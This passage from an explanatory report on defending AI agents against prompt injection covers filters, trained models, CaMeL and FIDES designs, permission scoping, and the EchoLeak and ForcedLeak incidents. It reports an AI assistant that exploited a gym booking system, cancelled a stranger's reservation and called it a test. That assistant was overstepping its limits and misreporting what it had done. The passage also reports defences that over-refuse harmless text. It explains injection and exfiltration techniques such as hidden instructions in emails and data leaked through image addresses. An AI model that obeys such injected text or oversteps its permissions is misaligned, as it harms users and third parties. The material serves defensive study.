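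Defenders reply that these measures still make attackers work harder. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, calling filters limited but useful for blocking some unsophisticated attacks. Their data show that the extra effort varies greatly by defence. Successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro needed a median of 13 attempts with no defence, 14 with spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. David C adds that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, and that failed tool calls along the way can alert the organisation. But if an attacker can buy access to the same platform and practise there, the buyer will see only the finished attack.

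### Newer defences

Sizhe Chen, who led the work on StruQ, is also the first author of a 2026 attempt to repair Meta-SecAlign. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, argue that its training goal was partly to blame. For each attacked example, Meta-SecAlign's training tries to minimise

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( P(good) / P₀(good) ) − log( P(bad) / P₀(bad) ) ] )

"Good" is the answer to the real task and "bad" is the answer to the injection. P is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and P₀ is the probability the original model gave it. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the comparison. The loss falls as the probability of the good answer rises relative to the bad one, measured against the same ratio in the original model. This comparison prevents the new model from drifting too far from the original and losing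 its general abilities.

Both probabilities are calculated from the attacked text, which easily fools the original model, so training holds the new model close to a bad example. SecPO's one change is to calculate P₀ from the same text without the injection. The trainers have this clean text because they made the attacked version by adding an injection to it. They also trained on harder attacks, making up to 240 attempts per example to find wording that worked on the model at that stage.

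On AgentDojo, with up to 800 adaptive attempts per task, attacks succeeded against the new model on 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign. The new model completed as many ordinary tasks as the undefended one. However, the developers ran these tests themselves, used only 80 tasks in the adaptive test, and assumed that the platform tells the model which text is untrusted. In a separate set of fixed attacks, 7.6% succeeded overall, but 12.3% did when the injection concerned the same subject as the task, such as a note about new bank details in an invoice.

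Results like these can also go out of date quickly, because attackers benefit from better models too. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) set groups of AI agents to search for injections together and share notes. The targets included Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with the defences outside the model switched off. It was the most resistant model in the study, but the strongest attackers still succeeded against it in about a third of scenarios when they used all their attempts. With about half as many attempts, they succeeded much less often, and most weaker attacking models failed completely. The injected instructions asked for harmless but irrelevant actions, so a model may be more likely to resist an obviously harmful one. A vendor's attack success rate should still come with a date and a description of the attacker.

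### Over-blocking

A defence can also fail by stopping legitimate work. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* that researchers should measure a defence's effect on general usefulness as well as on attacks.

Defences can over-block because they learn to react to particular words. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced a test for this called NotInject, made up of harmless sentences that a language model wrote using words much more common in attacks than in ordinary text. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the Granite filter flagged 1.8% of these texts when they contained one such word and 10.6% when they contained three. Two other filters flagged none.

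Trained models have the same problem. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested such models on 61 harmless samples. StruQ refused about 70% of those containing trigger words, including a note on how to "ignore" spaces when comparing two versions of a file. SecAlign refused few everyday samples but about half or more of those about security. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that inserting a single trigger word raised refusals by 40–50%, while similar words did not. It also found that accuracy fell sharply on harmless science and mathematics questions. Developers' claims of little or no loss may be accurate for the tests they chose, but those tests probably contained few texts of this kind.

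Good results on ordinary text don't guarantee good results on tool outputs. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) ran several filters on harmless outputs from simulated agent tasks. A Protect AI filter flagged only 1.2% of ordinary emails but 30% of the tool outputs in AgentDojo. Because one false alarm can end a task that involves many tool calls, the filter would have stopped 69% of tasks. PIGuard flagged almost as many tool outputs, even though its developers trained it specifically to avoid over-blocking and released it with NotInject (*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, 2026). Other filters flagged almost nothing, so buyers have a choice, but a low false-alarm rate is useful only if the filter also catches attacks.

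### A thousand false alarms

Because attacks are rare, even a filter with good error rates can overwhelm its users with false alarms. Suppose the invoice agent's mailbox receives 100,000 messages, of which 10 are hostile. The filter detects 95% of hostile messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. These illustrative figures produce the following averages.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
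|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless | 999.9 | 98,990.1 | 99,990 |

About 1,000 false alarms come with 9 or 10 real ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. A clerk who spends three minutes on each alarm needs about 50 hours to check them all. After a few hundred false alarms, the clerk may well start releasing messages without reading them properly.

The filter may also miss an attack. If it detects each one independently with probability 0.95, the chance that it catches all 10 is 0.95^10, or about 60%. But attacks are rarely independent, because an attacker who has found wording that passes the filter can use it in all 10 messages.

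Overall accuracy hides this problem. The filter in the example classifies about 99% of messages correctly, but a filter that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) describes the same problem in data from a Microsoft challenge, where fewer than 1% of attacks on an email assistant fully succeeded. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would reduce the 1,000 false alarms to about 100, which a clerk could reasonably check. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) cites earlier work that makes a very low false-alarm rate a primary requirement for this reason. Raising the filter's threshold can achieve such a rate, but it also lets more attacks through.

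### Evidence to request

For marking, a buyer should ask whether the platform chooses a new marker for every request. For training, the buyer should check whether an email arrives as outside data or as part of the user's message. The full context that the buyer requests to check the list of sources will also show this.

The vendor should mark the filter's position on a diagram of the agent's loop and list every input it does not scan, which might include images, attachments, tool descriptions, stored memory and messages from other agents. Many small classifiers can process only a limited length of text at once, so the vendor should also explain what happens to the rest of a long document. The buyer can check this by putting the same test injection on the first and last pages of a 50-page PDF.

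The vendor should state the filter's threshold, who can change it, and the rates of missed attacks and false alarms at that threshold. Otherwise it could quote the detection rate from a sensitive setting and the false-alarm rate from a lenient one. It should also describe the attacks used to measure the detection rate and say whether the attacker could adapt. The buyer can measure false alarms by running several thousand of its own past emails and tool results through the filter, after checking that they are harmless. A few hundred would not be enough to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 0.1% from zero.

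The buyer should ask what the platform does when the filter crashes or takes too long to respond. Some systems let the content through so that work can continue, so an attacker who can overload the filter can get content past it. To test this, the vendor can stop the filter on a test system and send the agent an invoice. The log should show that the platform held the invoice, passed none of its text to the model and alerted an administrator.

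## Keeping untrusted text away from decisions: defences in the system's design

Marking, training and filtering make the model less likely to follow hostile text. Other defences are designed on the assumption that the model will follow it, and use ordinary software to keep the text away from important decisions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets out the aim that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input should be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

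*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to Biba's 1977 security model, in which a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to that data's level and may no longer change anything above it. For an agent, this means its privileges fall to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. A supplier can't prepare payments in the company's accounts, so once the invoice agent has read a supplier's email, it shouldn't be able to either.

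The rule would make the agent useless if applied that literally. The designs in this group are meant to let the agent pay the invoice without letting the supplier's text influence the payment. Two attacks show how well each design works. In one, an attachment contains an instruction to forward the company's supplier contracts to an outside address. In the other, the invoice contains no instructions but has a false bank account number in the usual place.

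### Fixing the plan before reading

In plan-then-execute, the model lists its tool calls before it reads anything from outside, and software then runs only those calls. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use the example of an assistant that has to email today's schedule to the user's boss. Its plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to send an email to the boss's address. Malicious instructions in a calendar entry can't add a call or change the address, but they can change the body of the email, because the model writes that after reading the calendar.

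Suppose the clerk asks the invoice agent to process the day's invoices. The plan is to read each message, find the order number, look up the order, prepare the payment and draft a reply. The instruction to forward the contracts fails even if the model obeys it, because forwarding isn't in the plan. But the false account number still ends up in the payment, because the plan already included a payment and left the account number to be filled in from the invoice.

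Hostile text in the invoice could also make the model copy a contract into the reply, if the plan includes checking that contract for payment terms. A fixed plan limits which calls run but has much less control over the data passed to them.

A simpler related defence, the tool filter, has the model choose the tools for a task at the start and switches off the rest. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tested it on AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, where successful attacks fell from 152 to 20. The remaining attacks presumably used tools the task needed, which for an invoice agent would include the payment tool.

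### Two models, one of them without tools

The dual-model pattern, which the developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, uses a privileged model to plan and call tools and a quarantined model, which has no tools, to read outside text. Ordinary software called the orchestrator carries data between them so that the privileged model never sees the outside text. For example, when the quarantined model finds an order number, the orchestrator stores it under a name such as $ORDER and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model can then request a lookup of $ORDER, and the orchestrator fills in the actual number when it makes the call.

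Even if the hidden order to forward contracts takes over the quarantined model completely, the model can only return a wrong answer. The false account number works without taking over anything, because the quarantined model correctly returns the attacker's number when asked for the account on the invoice, and the orchestrator puts it into the payment.

Software can also restrict what the quarantined model may return. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that collects a month's invoices for an accounts department. The quarantined model reads each file and can answer only yes or no when asked whether it is an invoice, so the worst a malicious file can cause is being wrongly counted as an invoice. This works well for yes-or-no questions and short lists of choices, but it doesn't protect bank details, because a false account number has the same format as a real one.

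### CaMeL: a program, labels and a policy

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, takes the separation further. The privileged model turns the trusted request into a short program, and an interpreter made of ordinary software runs it. For one invoice, the program might look like this:

```
invoice  = mailbox.read_next()
order_no = ask_quarantined("Which order number?", invoice)
order    = purchasing.look_up(order_no)
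account  = ask_quarantined("Which bank account?", invoice)
payments.prepare(order.supplier, order.amount, account)
```

The interpreter labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a policy. In the last line, the label on `account` shows that the number came from an outside email. If the policy requires payee details to come from the supplier register, the interpreter refuses the payment.

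Without that single line of policy, the payment goes to the attacker even if the label is accurate. Somebody at the vendor, the integrator or the company has to think of the policy and write it.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text as the undefended agent, which would usually make it cost more to run because vendors usually charge by the amount of text.

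CaMeL's threat model excludes some real attacks. Its developers don't claim that it stops text that merely misleads, such as a poisoned document that produces a false summary. They also demonstrated two side channels, which are ways of learning private data from how a program behaves. In one, the attacker causes an error that occurs only if the private data has a certain value, and learns the value from whether the program stops.

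### FIDES and the label rule

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built, keeps the ordinary agent loop. The model still sees results as it goes and chooses its next step, and labels determine which steps the software will allow. Every piece of data has one label for trust and one for confidentiality. If the agent produces z from the inputs x₁ to xₙ, then

label(z) = label(x₁) ⊔ label(x₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ)

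The symbol ⊔, called a join, gives the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each input's label. Trust has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. T ⊔ T is T, and any join that includes U is U, so a result is no more trusted than its least trusted input. A model's output, like a note in the agent's memory, takes the join of the labels of everything in the context, so one untrusted email from a supplier makes everything the model writes afterwards untrusted.

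The confidentiality label can be the set of people allowed to read the data, in which case the join keeps only those who appear in every set. Suppose the clerk and the finance director may read a contract, and the clerk and the supplier may read an email. For a reply that draws on both,

{clerk, director} ∩ {clerk, supplier} = {clerk}

and software should refuse to send it to the supplier. This rule covers the gap that the fixed plan left, when the injection had the model copy a contract into a planned reply.

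Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first allows a consequential tool call only if it is based on trusted data. The second allows data to be sent only to recipients who are permitted to read it by the data's label. A developer can apply the first policy to individual arguments of a tool call. A messaging tool, for example, might require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted message. The invoice agent's payment tool would need a trusted account number and amount, but could accept an untrusted payment reference.

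FIDES stores less trusted results in variables, as in the dual-model pattern, so that the first email does not make the context untrusted. The model can query a variable through a quarantined model or open it directly, which triggers restrictions. Labels can also record how much information an answer can carry. For example, a policy might allow a yes or no answer, which carries a single bit, to influence an action but block free text from doing so.

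Under Costa and colleagues' method, the result of a tool call also takes on the labels of its arguments. If the agent searches the supplier register for a name it found in an invoice, the account number it retrieves is labelled untrusted, even though finance staff entered it. A policy that requires a trusted account number would then block legitimate payments as well as fraudulent ones.

The company could have the agent search the register by the sender's address instead, if software has authenticated the address and labelled it trusted. An attacker who had taken over a supplier's mailbox could then only make the company pay that supplier's real account. Alternatively, the policy could make an exception for anything the register returns. It would still block the false account number, but hostile text could affect which registered supplier the agent selects, so the company might pay the wrong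 one.

### What the AgentDojo results measured

With policies switched on, Costa and colleagues counted no successful attacks against FIDES. Three attacks succeeded under AgentDojo's own scoring, but the team reclassified them after inspecting them. Across the designs they tested, they did not count an attack as successful if software had blocked the call, the policy permitted the action, or the attack only changed some text.

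The zero is less surprising because the team labelled a field untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. The software therefore knew in advance where hostile text could appear. The test is good evidence that correct labels and policies stop these attacks, but not that a company would label its own mailbox, registers and file stores correctly. The policies also didn't check tool arguments, so the test didn't measure protection against a false account number in an otherwise legitimate payment.

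The same tests also measured how much the protection reduced the agents' usefulness. This table gives the share of tasks that agents running GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Workplace chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with policy | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

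Banking is the closest of the four to the invoice agent, and FIDES completed only about half of those tasks. Costa and colleagues say most of the failures were intended. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. Other failures came from the model confusing variable names or making unnecessary calls, and a better model helps with those. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Both models are now old, so current ones may well lose fewer tasks.

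### Do these designs cost too much?

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, accept that designs of this kind have lowered task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, but argue that the comparison is unfair. A task counts against the protected agent if software blocks one call, whereas the undefended agent is scored as if a person had approved every call it makes. Commercial agents often ask a person before doing anything consequential, and the usual scores don't count the work of approving these actions.

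They instead count how many approvals an agent needs. An agent with labels has to ask for approval only when a call breaks the policy. On AgentDojo, even a basic label system reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss in completed tasks. The team then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES in which the model knows the policies and can plan around them. It reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9, and completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES when no approvals were available.

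Some of that saving comes from asking a different question. Prudentia can ask the user to endorse a document, which relabels it as trusted, instead of approving each action that follows from it. For an email with ten jobs in it, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. That is convenient if the email is honest. But if a clerk endorses an invoice after looking at the page, the white paragraph that the clerk couldn't see becomes trusted too. Kolluri and colleagues measured approvals without any attack and assumed that people would approve the calls in successful runs, so their figures don't include this risk. (Most of the team works at Microsoft, which is putting FIDES into its products.)

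The objection about usefulness is strong for a general assistant whose users ask it to sort out whatever is in their inbox. It is weaker for the invoice agent, which follows nearly the same steps every day. An engineer can write the plan once, have the quarantined model extract only an order number, and take everything else from internal records. Unusual invoices would go to a person, and the company can count how many there were in last year's mail before it buys anything.

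### Attackers who know the defence

Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Most of these defences acted on the model or its text. Narisetty and colleagues point out that designs enforced outside the model have been tested far less against adaptive attacks. Their experiment covers one such system, Progent, which checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a list of rules.

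Progent enforces its rules deterministically, but a language model writes those rules and can loosen them as results arrive. The attack tried to get that model to permit the attacker's action by describing it as a routine step that somebody had already authorised.

Without a defence, standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time. With Progent, 4.2% of standard attacks and 2.6% of adaptive attacks succeeded. The adaptive attack may have succeeded slightly less often because its gentler wording made the agent itself less likely to follow it. Progent also reduced task completion under standard attack from 45% to 27%, and the agent made about 15 times as many model calls per task.

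This is only slightly encouraging. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, with eight user tasks from each of three task groups. In one of those groups, no attack worked even without a defence. The team tried one handwritten attack template, did not use automated search to find others, and did not test CaMeL or FIDES. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds security tools on the same approach, acknowledge that the result doesn't settle the matter.

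*APEX* (2026) reports stronger results for a newer system, which turns the user's request into a contract before the agent reads anything. The contract lists the permitted actions and how the agent may obtain each argument. In the main example, an attacker uses a poisoned result to try to add an extra recipient to an email, along with bank account numbers from rows the task hadn't selected, and the system blocks the message. The developers report that no attacks succeeded on five of six benchmarks and 0.56% succeeded on the sixth. They also report that none of their own adaptive attacks succeeded. These results have not yet been independently confirmed.

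*APEX* also says it doesn't try to prevent harm when the user's own request authorises what the attacker wants. If the clerk tells the agent to pay the account shown on the invoice, a payment to the false number matches the contract exactly. To prevent this, a company has to change what the clerk is allowed to authorise.

### What the proofs cover

Unlike a benchmark of specific attacks, a proof can cover every attack that fits its assumptions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) defines security precisely enough to allow such proofs. Its definition compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and controls, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an attacker can learn no private information from it beyond what they could learn from the reference agent. For example, an assistant meant to send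 its user's availability to anyone who asks for a meeting can pass, but it fails if an injection makes it also send a password reset code.

Dongol's main result concerns a "fence", which withdraws tools when the agent first reads untrusted text. If the fence withdraws every tool that an injection could call and never restores one, the agent is secure in this sense whatever its plan. The invoice agent could lose its forwarding tool without any effect on its work, because its plan never uses that tool. Losing the payment tool would stop the day's work as soon as the agent read the first email.

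The theorem assumes that each injection contains instructions for a single tool call, and that private data doesn't affect when the model follows an injection. For the theorem to hold, the software around the agent must also route every tool call and every read through the monitor, ensure that refused calls have no effect an outsider can see, and erase everything the model has kept from untrusted text when a new session starts. Outsiders must also be unable to write to the trusted sources, so a calendar that accepts invitations from anyone can't be one of them.

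Dongol then modelled 25 small agents and used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to establish which were secure. Several familiar arrangements failed:

- A dual-model agent without labels leaks, because the quarantined model can copy private notes into an answer that the plan then sends.
- Labels in the style of CaMeL close that route, but information can still escape if the plan chooses between two actions on the basis of a quarantined answer. Suppose the agent sends one of two stock replies depending on whether an invoice matches the contract. Hostile text can make the answer depend on some other fact in the contract, and the supplier learns it from which reply arrives. CaMeL has a stricter mode intended to prevent this, which Dongol leaves for later work.
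- A fence that comes after the first untrusted read leaves an interval in which an injected call can run.
- If a person approves the use of a tool without approving the exact call, an injected call can use up the approval first.

These results apply to simplified models of the designs, so a product with the same name may do better or worse. The definition covers only leaks, so it excludes an injection that makes the agent pay the wrong account without revealing anything. It also excludes agents in which the model chooses each call as it goes, which is how most commercial agents work. A vendor that cites a proof of security should say what the proof covers. For the invoice agent, a proof about secrecy would cover the contracts, but protecting the money would still depend on the payment policy.

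### Which products use them

Microsoft has gone furthest. Its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's software kit for building agents. The release includes both kinds of label, automatic propagation, a policy check before each tool call and an optional quarantined model. FIDES is experimental, and an agent built with Agent Framework has this protection only if its developers switched it on.

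By default, the software treats results from unlabelled tools as trusted and public. If a developer forgot to label a new mail connector, a stranger's email would reach the model as trusted text, and the policy check would not flag it. Microsoft acknowledges this and has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. It also warns that one untrusted item normally restricts the rest of a run, and that approval requests don't show users the full detail of the labels.

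Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a second trial, in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that developers run from the command line. An experimental setting makes the agent track labels and apply policies, so far only for selected tools from GitHub's own tool server. The policy would stop the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated, because an agent that has read both a public issue and a private repository can't post publicly without review.

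GitHub's server labels files from private repositories as trusted, even though outsiders may have written some of them. If an outsider wrote a file, the label is wrong, and the software will treat the file as trusted even when it enforces the policy correctly.

Google's Chrome agent uses a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, to check the actions its main model proposes. Google says the dual-model pattern and CaMeL partly inspired the critic. But the critic relies on a model's judgement, whereas CaMeL relies on an interpreter that checks labels. A salesperson who describes a product as "based on CaMeL" could mean either design, and only the interpreter gives the buyer a deterministic control.

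### Evidence to request

The first document to ask for is a data-flow diagram of one complete task. For the invoice agent, it should show where each argument of the payment call comes from and which models could alter it on the way. An arrow from the invoice to the account number means the false-account attack works unless a policy stops it. The diagram should also show whether the software locks the plan before the agent reads the mailbox, and what happens if the agent needs a step outside it.

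The buyer should then ask for the policy in the form the software runs. A summary such as "sensitive actions require trusted data" doesn't show whether the rule covers the account number or only the decision to make a payment. The vendor should point to the line that requires payee details to come from the supplier register, and say who can change it and whether a model ever writes the rules or loosens them.

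The list of trusted components should name everything whose failure would defeat the design. This usually includes the planner, the interpreter, the policy engine, the tools and the code that assigns labels. For each component, the vendor should state whether it contains a language model and whether it ever receives outside text. The buyer should also ask what label the platform gives unlabelled tools by default, which should not be "trusted" for a payment agent.

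Exceptions need their own list, covering every way data can become more trusted or a blocked call can go ahead. These include a user's endorsement of a document, yes-or-no answers that the policy accepts from a quarantined model, results from the supplier register, and administrator overrides. The log should record each use of an exception. If clerks endorse most of the invoices they receive, the labels protect very little.

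These designs are easier to test than a filter or a trained model, because the buyer doesn't need to find an injection that works. On a test system, the vendor can replace the quarantined model with a short script that always returns a false account number. It can also replace the planning model with one that requests a forwarding call after the first email. The log should show that software refused both calls and which rule it applied. The vendor should then process an ordinary invoice under the same settings and show that its payment reaches the queue, since software that refuses every call would also pass the first test.

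## Operating scope: limits on tools, permissions, destinations and approvals

Requiring bank details to come from the supplier register protects only one part of one tool call. The invoice agent needs other limits too, because with a general-purpose database tool it could change the details in the register and then pass the check. An agent's operating scope is the set of tasks, data, tools, destinations and amounts that the organisation authorises for it. This scope usually starts as a sentence in a project document, and it protects the organisation only as far as ordinary software enforces it.

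### From a written purpose to a check on every call

Suppose the company writes that the agent "matches suppliers' invoices to purchase orders, drafts replies and prepares payments for a clerk to release". The easiest way to apply this description is to paste it into the system prompt and add that the agent must do nothing else. A well-trained model will usually comply, but it may still follow instructions injected into a supplier's PDF. If the payment tool accepts any account number and amount, an attacker whose injection works can choose both.

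The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules as well as constraints that an agent can't override. A rule can be a line in the system prompt, but a constraint, such as a payment tool that rejects unknown accounts, still works after an injection has succeeded.

The first step in turning the sentence into constraints is to limit the agent's tools. The invoice agent has to read messages, look up orders and suppliers, draft replies and prepare payments. It doesn't need a tool that can run arbitrary database queries or send arbitrary web requests. Even a short list gives little protection if the tools on it are broad. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, told a conference that allow-lists had made some attacks easier because they already permitted the commands the attacker needed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026).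 He also described agents whose own output had changed the boundaries of their sandbox, the restricted environment they ran in. An agent should therefore have no way to edit the settings that define its limits.

In a sponsored SC Media column from August 2026, an author from the security company Sophos recommends "sealed" tools. With these, a separate program makes each network request in a fixed form and allows only the destinations the tool needs. The model can choose a tool and fill in its parameters, but it can't write the request itself. The author found no single project that provides all of this, so an integrator may have to build part of it. Sandboxes are more widely available, but the author warns that they don't stop an agent from misusing the tools and credentials its job requires.

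The next step is to limit what the model can put in each parameter. For the invoice agent's payment tool, the rule might look like this:

```
allow payments.prepare(order, supplier, account, amount) only if
    the agent's credential is valid for this job
    and the clerk who started the job may prepare payments
    and supplier = order.supplier
    and account  = supplier_register(supplier).account
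    and already_prepared(order) + amount ≤ order.total
    and already_prepared(order) + amount ≤ £10,000
    and prepared_today + amount ≤ £100,000
otherwise refuse the call and log the condition that failed
```

The limits on the order take earlier payments into account, so the agent can't pay the same invoice twice or get a £15,000 payment through by splitting it in two. The daily total caps the loss if somebody gets around the other conditions.

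The second condition deals with ordinary misuse. An agent often has wider rights than the person using it, so the platform should permit only what falls within all three of these sets:

permitted actions = agent's rights ∩ requester's rights ∩ actions the task needs

The requester's rights would have stopped the insider in the patching example. Against a hostile invoice, protection depends on the task's limits.

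### Identity, credentials and out-of-date permissions

If the invoice agent works through the clerk's login, it gains all of the clerk's rights, and the payment system can't record which of them prepared a payment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want developers to give each agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. This is difficult because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, common login standards assume predictable software and a single authenticated party. A payment call from the invoice agent involves both the agent and the clerk, and the payment system needs to check both.

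A credential is the password, key or token that lets the agent into another system. If a stolen credential never expires, an attacker can keep using it until someone notices. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job ends. For high-impact actions, they recommend issuing credentials only when the agent needs them. The Sophos author adds that the model should never see a credential. A separate program can fetch it from secure storage and attach it to the request. But if the model chooses the web address, an injection can make that program send the credential to the attacker. A sealed tool prevents this by fixing the address.

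If a credential expires after an hour but an administrator withdraws the agent's payment rights after five minutes, the agent could go on preparing payments for another 55 minutes. Checking the agent's rights at each call prevents this. The agencies recommend a central policy decision point, a service outside the agent that allows or refuses every request under the current rules. If that service fails, the platform should hold the payment until the service recovers.

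Two scenarios in the agencies' guidance show what can happen without such checks. In the first, an attacker controlled the procurement agent through one minor tool. The organisation had given the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and had reviewed those permissions only at deployment. Other agents came to trust its actions. Giving the tool its own narrow credential would have limited the damage.

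In the other scenario, an agent sorts customer support tickets and retrieves account information. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without a thorough review and grants broad access at start-up. After an attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on permission decisions it stored when it started, so the attacker can use sensitive account functions that should have required a new check. Because the agent is poorly isolated from other agents, the attacker also reaches those that handle billing and refunds.

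Both scenarios show that a permission can be reasonable when someone grants it and become dangerous later, as with Hardy's compiler. The agencies invented these scenarios, so the scenarios don't show how often such failures happen.

### Exceeding the scope with no attacker present

Agents can also exceed their scope while carrying out an ordinary request. In August 2026 an Australian man asked an AI assistant to book him into a popular gym class. He was using Anthropic's Claude through OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a model carry out tasks. The assistant booked places months further ahead than the gym's rules allowed, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*.

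Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked the assistant whether he could move up. The assistant found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the top of the list. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) quotes messages in which the assistant described the removal as a test and told Andrew he was now third. When he asked it to undo the cancellation, it said it couldn't.

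The published details come largely from Andrew and his assistant's messages, and neither Anthropic nor the booking software's developer had responded to requests for comment. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) called the incident Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), issued the day after the first news report, describes "unapproved modifications" and classifies the case as specification gaming, in which an agent meets an objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user wanted.

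The gym's website showed members the booking rules, but the underlying software didn't enforce them. A person using the website would probably never have noticed. A company makes the same mistake when it puts its limits only in a system prompt.

Engadget asks what Andrew should have done differently, since few people would think to tell an assistant not to hack anything or remove anyone from a list. Nobody can write down every shortcut in advance, which is a good reason to specify what an agent may do and have software refuse everything else. A booking tool that could reserve a place for Andrew and cancel only his own bookings would have given the assistant no way to remove a stranger.

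The invoice agent could fail in a similar way. A clerk under pressure from a supplier might ask it to get a £15,000 invoice paid today. Without a limit on the whole order, the agent might split the payment to avoid the approval required for larger amounts. An injection filter would not detect a problem, because there is nothing improper in the clerk's request.

### EchoLeak: an outside email and a permitted address

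Limits on payments don't protect the contracts the agent can read, so the company also has to control every route by which data can leave, including routes that don't look like tools. For example, when a chat window displays a picture from the web, the browser requests it from a server, and whoever runs that server can record the web address requested. If a prompt injection makes the model write a picture address containing private data into its reply, the data leaves as soon as the reply is displayed.

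EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their mailboxes, files, internal sites and Teams chats. Ravia's team at the security firm Aim found that an email from any outside sender could redirect Copilot (*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, 2025). The team wrote the email so that Copilot would retrieve it for questions on many subjects. The email contained instructions for the model to put the most sensitive information in its context into a web address. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

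Four safeguards failed in turn:

- Microsoft's injection classifier let the email through because its instructions appeared to address a human reader.
- Software that removed outside links and images from Copilot's replies didn't recognise every way of writing them.
- The web page had a content security policy, a list of sites from which the browser may load images. It blocked the researchers' own server but permitted a Microsoft Teams address that would fetch content from other sites on request.
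- Copilot normally names the sources of an answer, but the email persuaded it to leave that email out.

The content security policy was a deterministic control, and the browser applied it correctly. It failed because its list of permitted addresses included one that could forward a request to anyone.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May (Infosecurity Magazine, *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2025). Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install (Information Security Buzz). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study, calls it the first known case of an attacker-style injection extracting data from an AI system in commercial use. But it was a demonstration, and Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected.

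Ravia says that, as far as his team knows, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Aim was selling a defence against this type of attack. But if Ravia is right, even a careful customer depended entirely on Microsoft to control what Copilot's chat window could load.

### ForcedLeak: a public form and an expired domain

The security firm Noma found a similar weakness in Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform, later in 2025. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature turns enquiries from a public website form into customer records, so anyone who could fill in the form could write text that the agent might read.

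The Noma researchers hid instructions in a form. Agentforce carried them out along with the legitimate ones, searched the customer database for sensitive information about sales leads and sent it out in an image request (The Hacker News, 2025). Salesforce had a list of permitted destinations, but one domain on it had expired, as Willison describes, so the researchers registered it and received the data on their own server.

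Salesforce recovered the domain. From 8 September 2025 it also enforced Trusted URLs, which stops agents from sending output to addresses outside an approved list. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* (2025) notes that customers' administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed. The list gives customers more control, but also makes them responsible for noticing when a domain on it expires.

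In August, Salesforce had already turned on human confirmation for several standard Agentforce actions, including password resets and order cancellations. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* describe this as a general measure against prompt injection and advise customers to require confirmation for their own sensitive custom actions. Confirming those actions wouldn't have stopped ForcedLeak, because the data left in an image request that didn't need approval.

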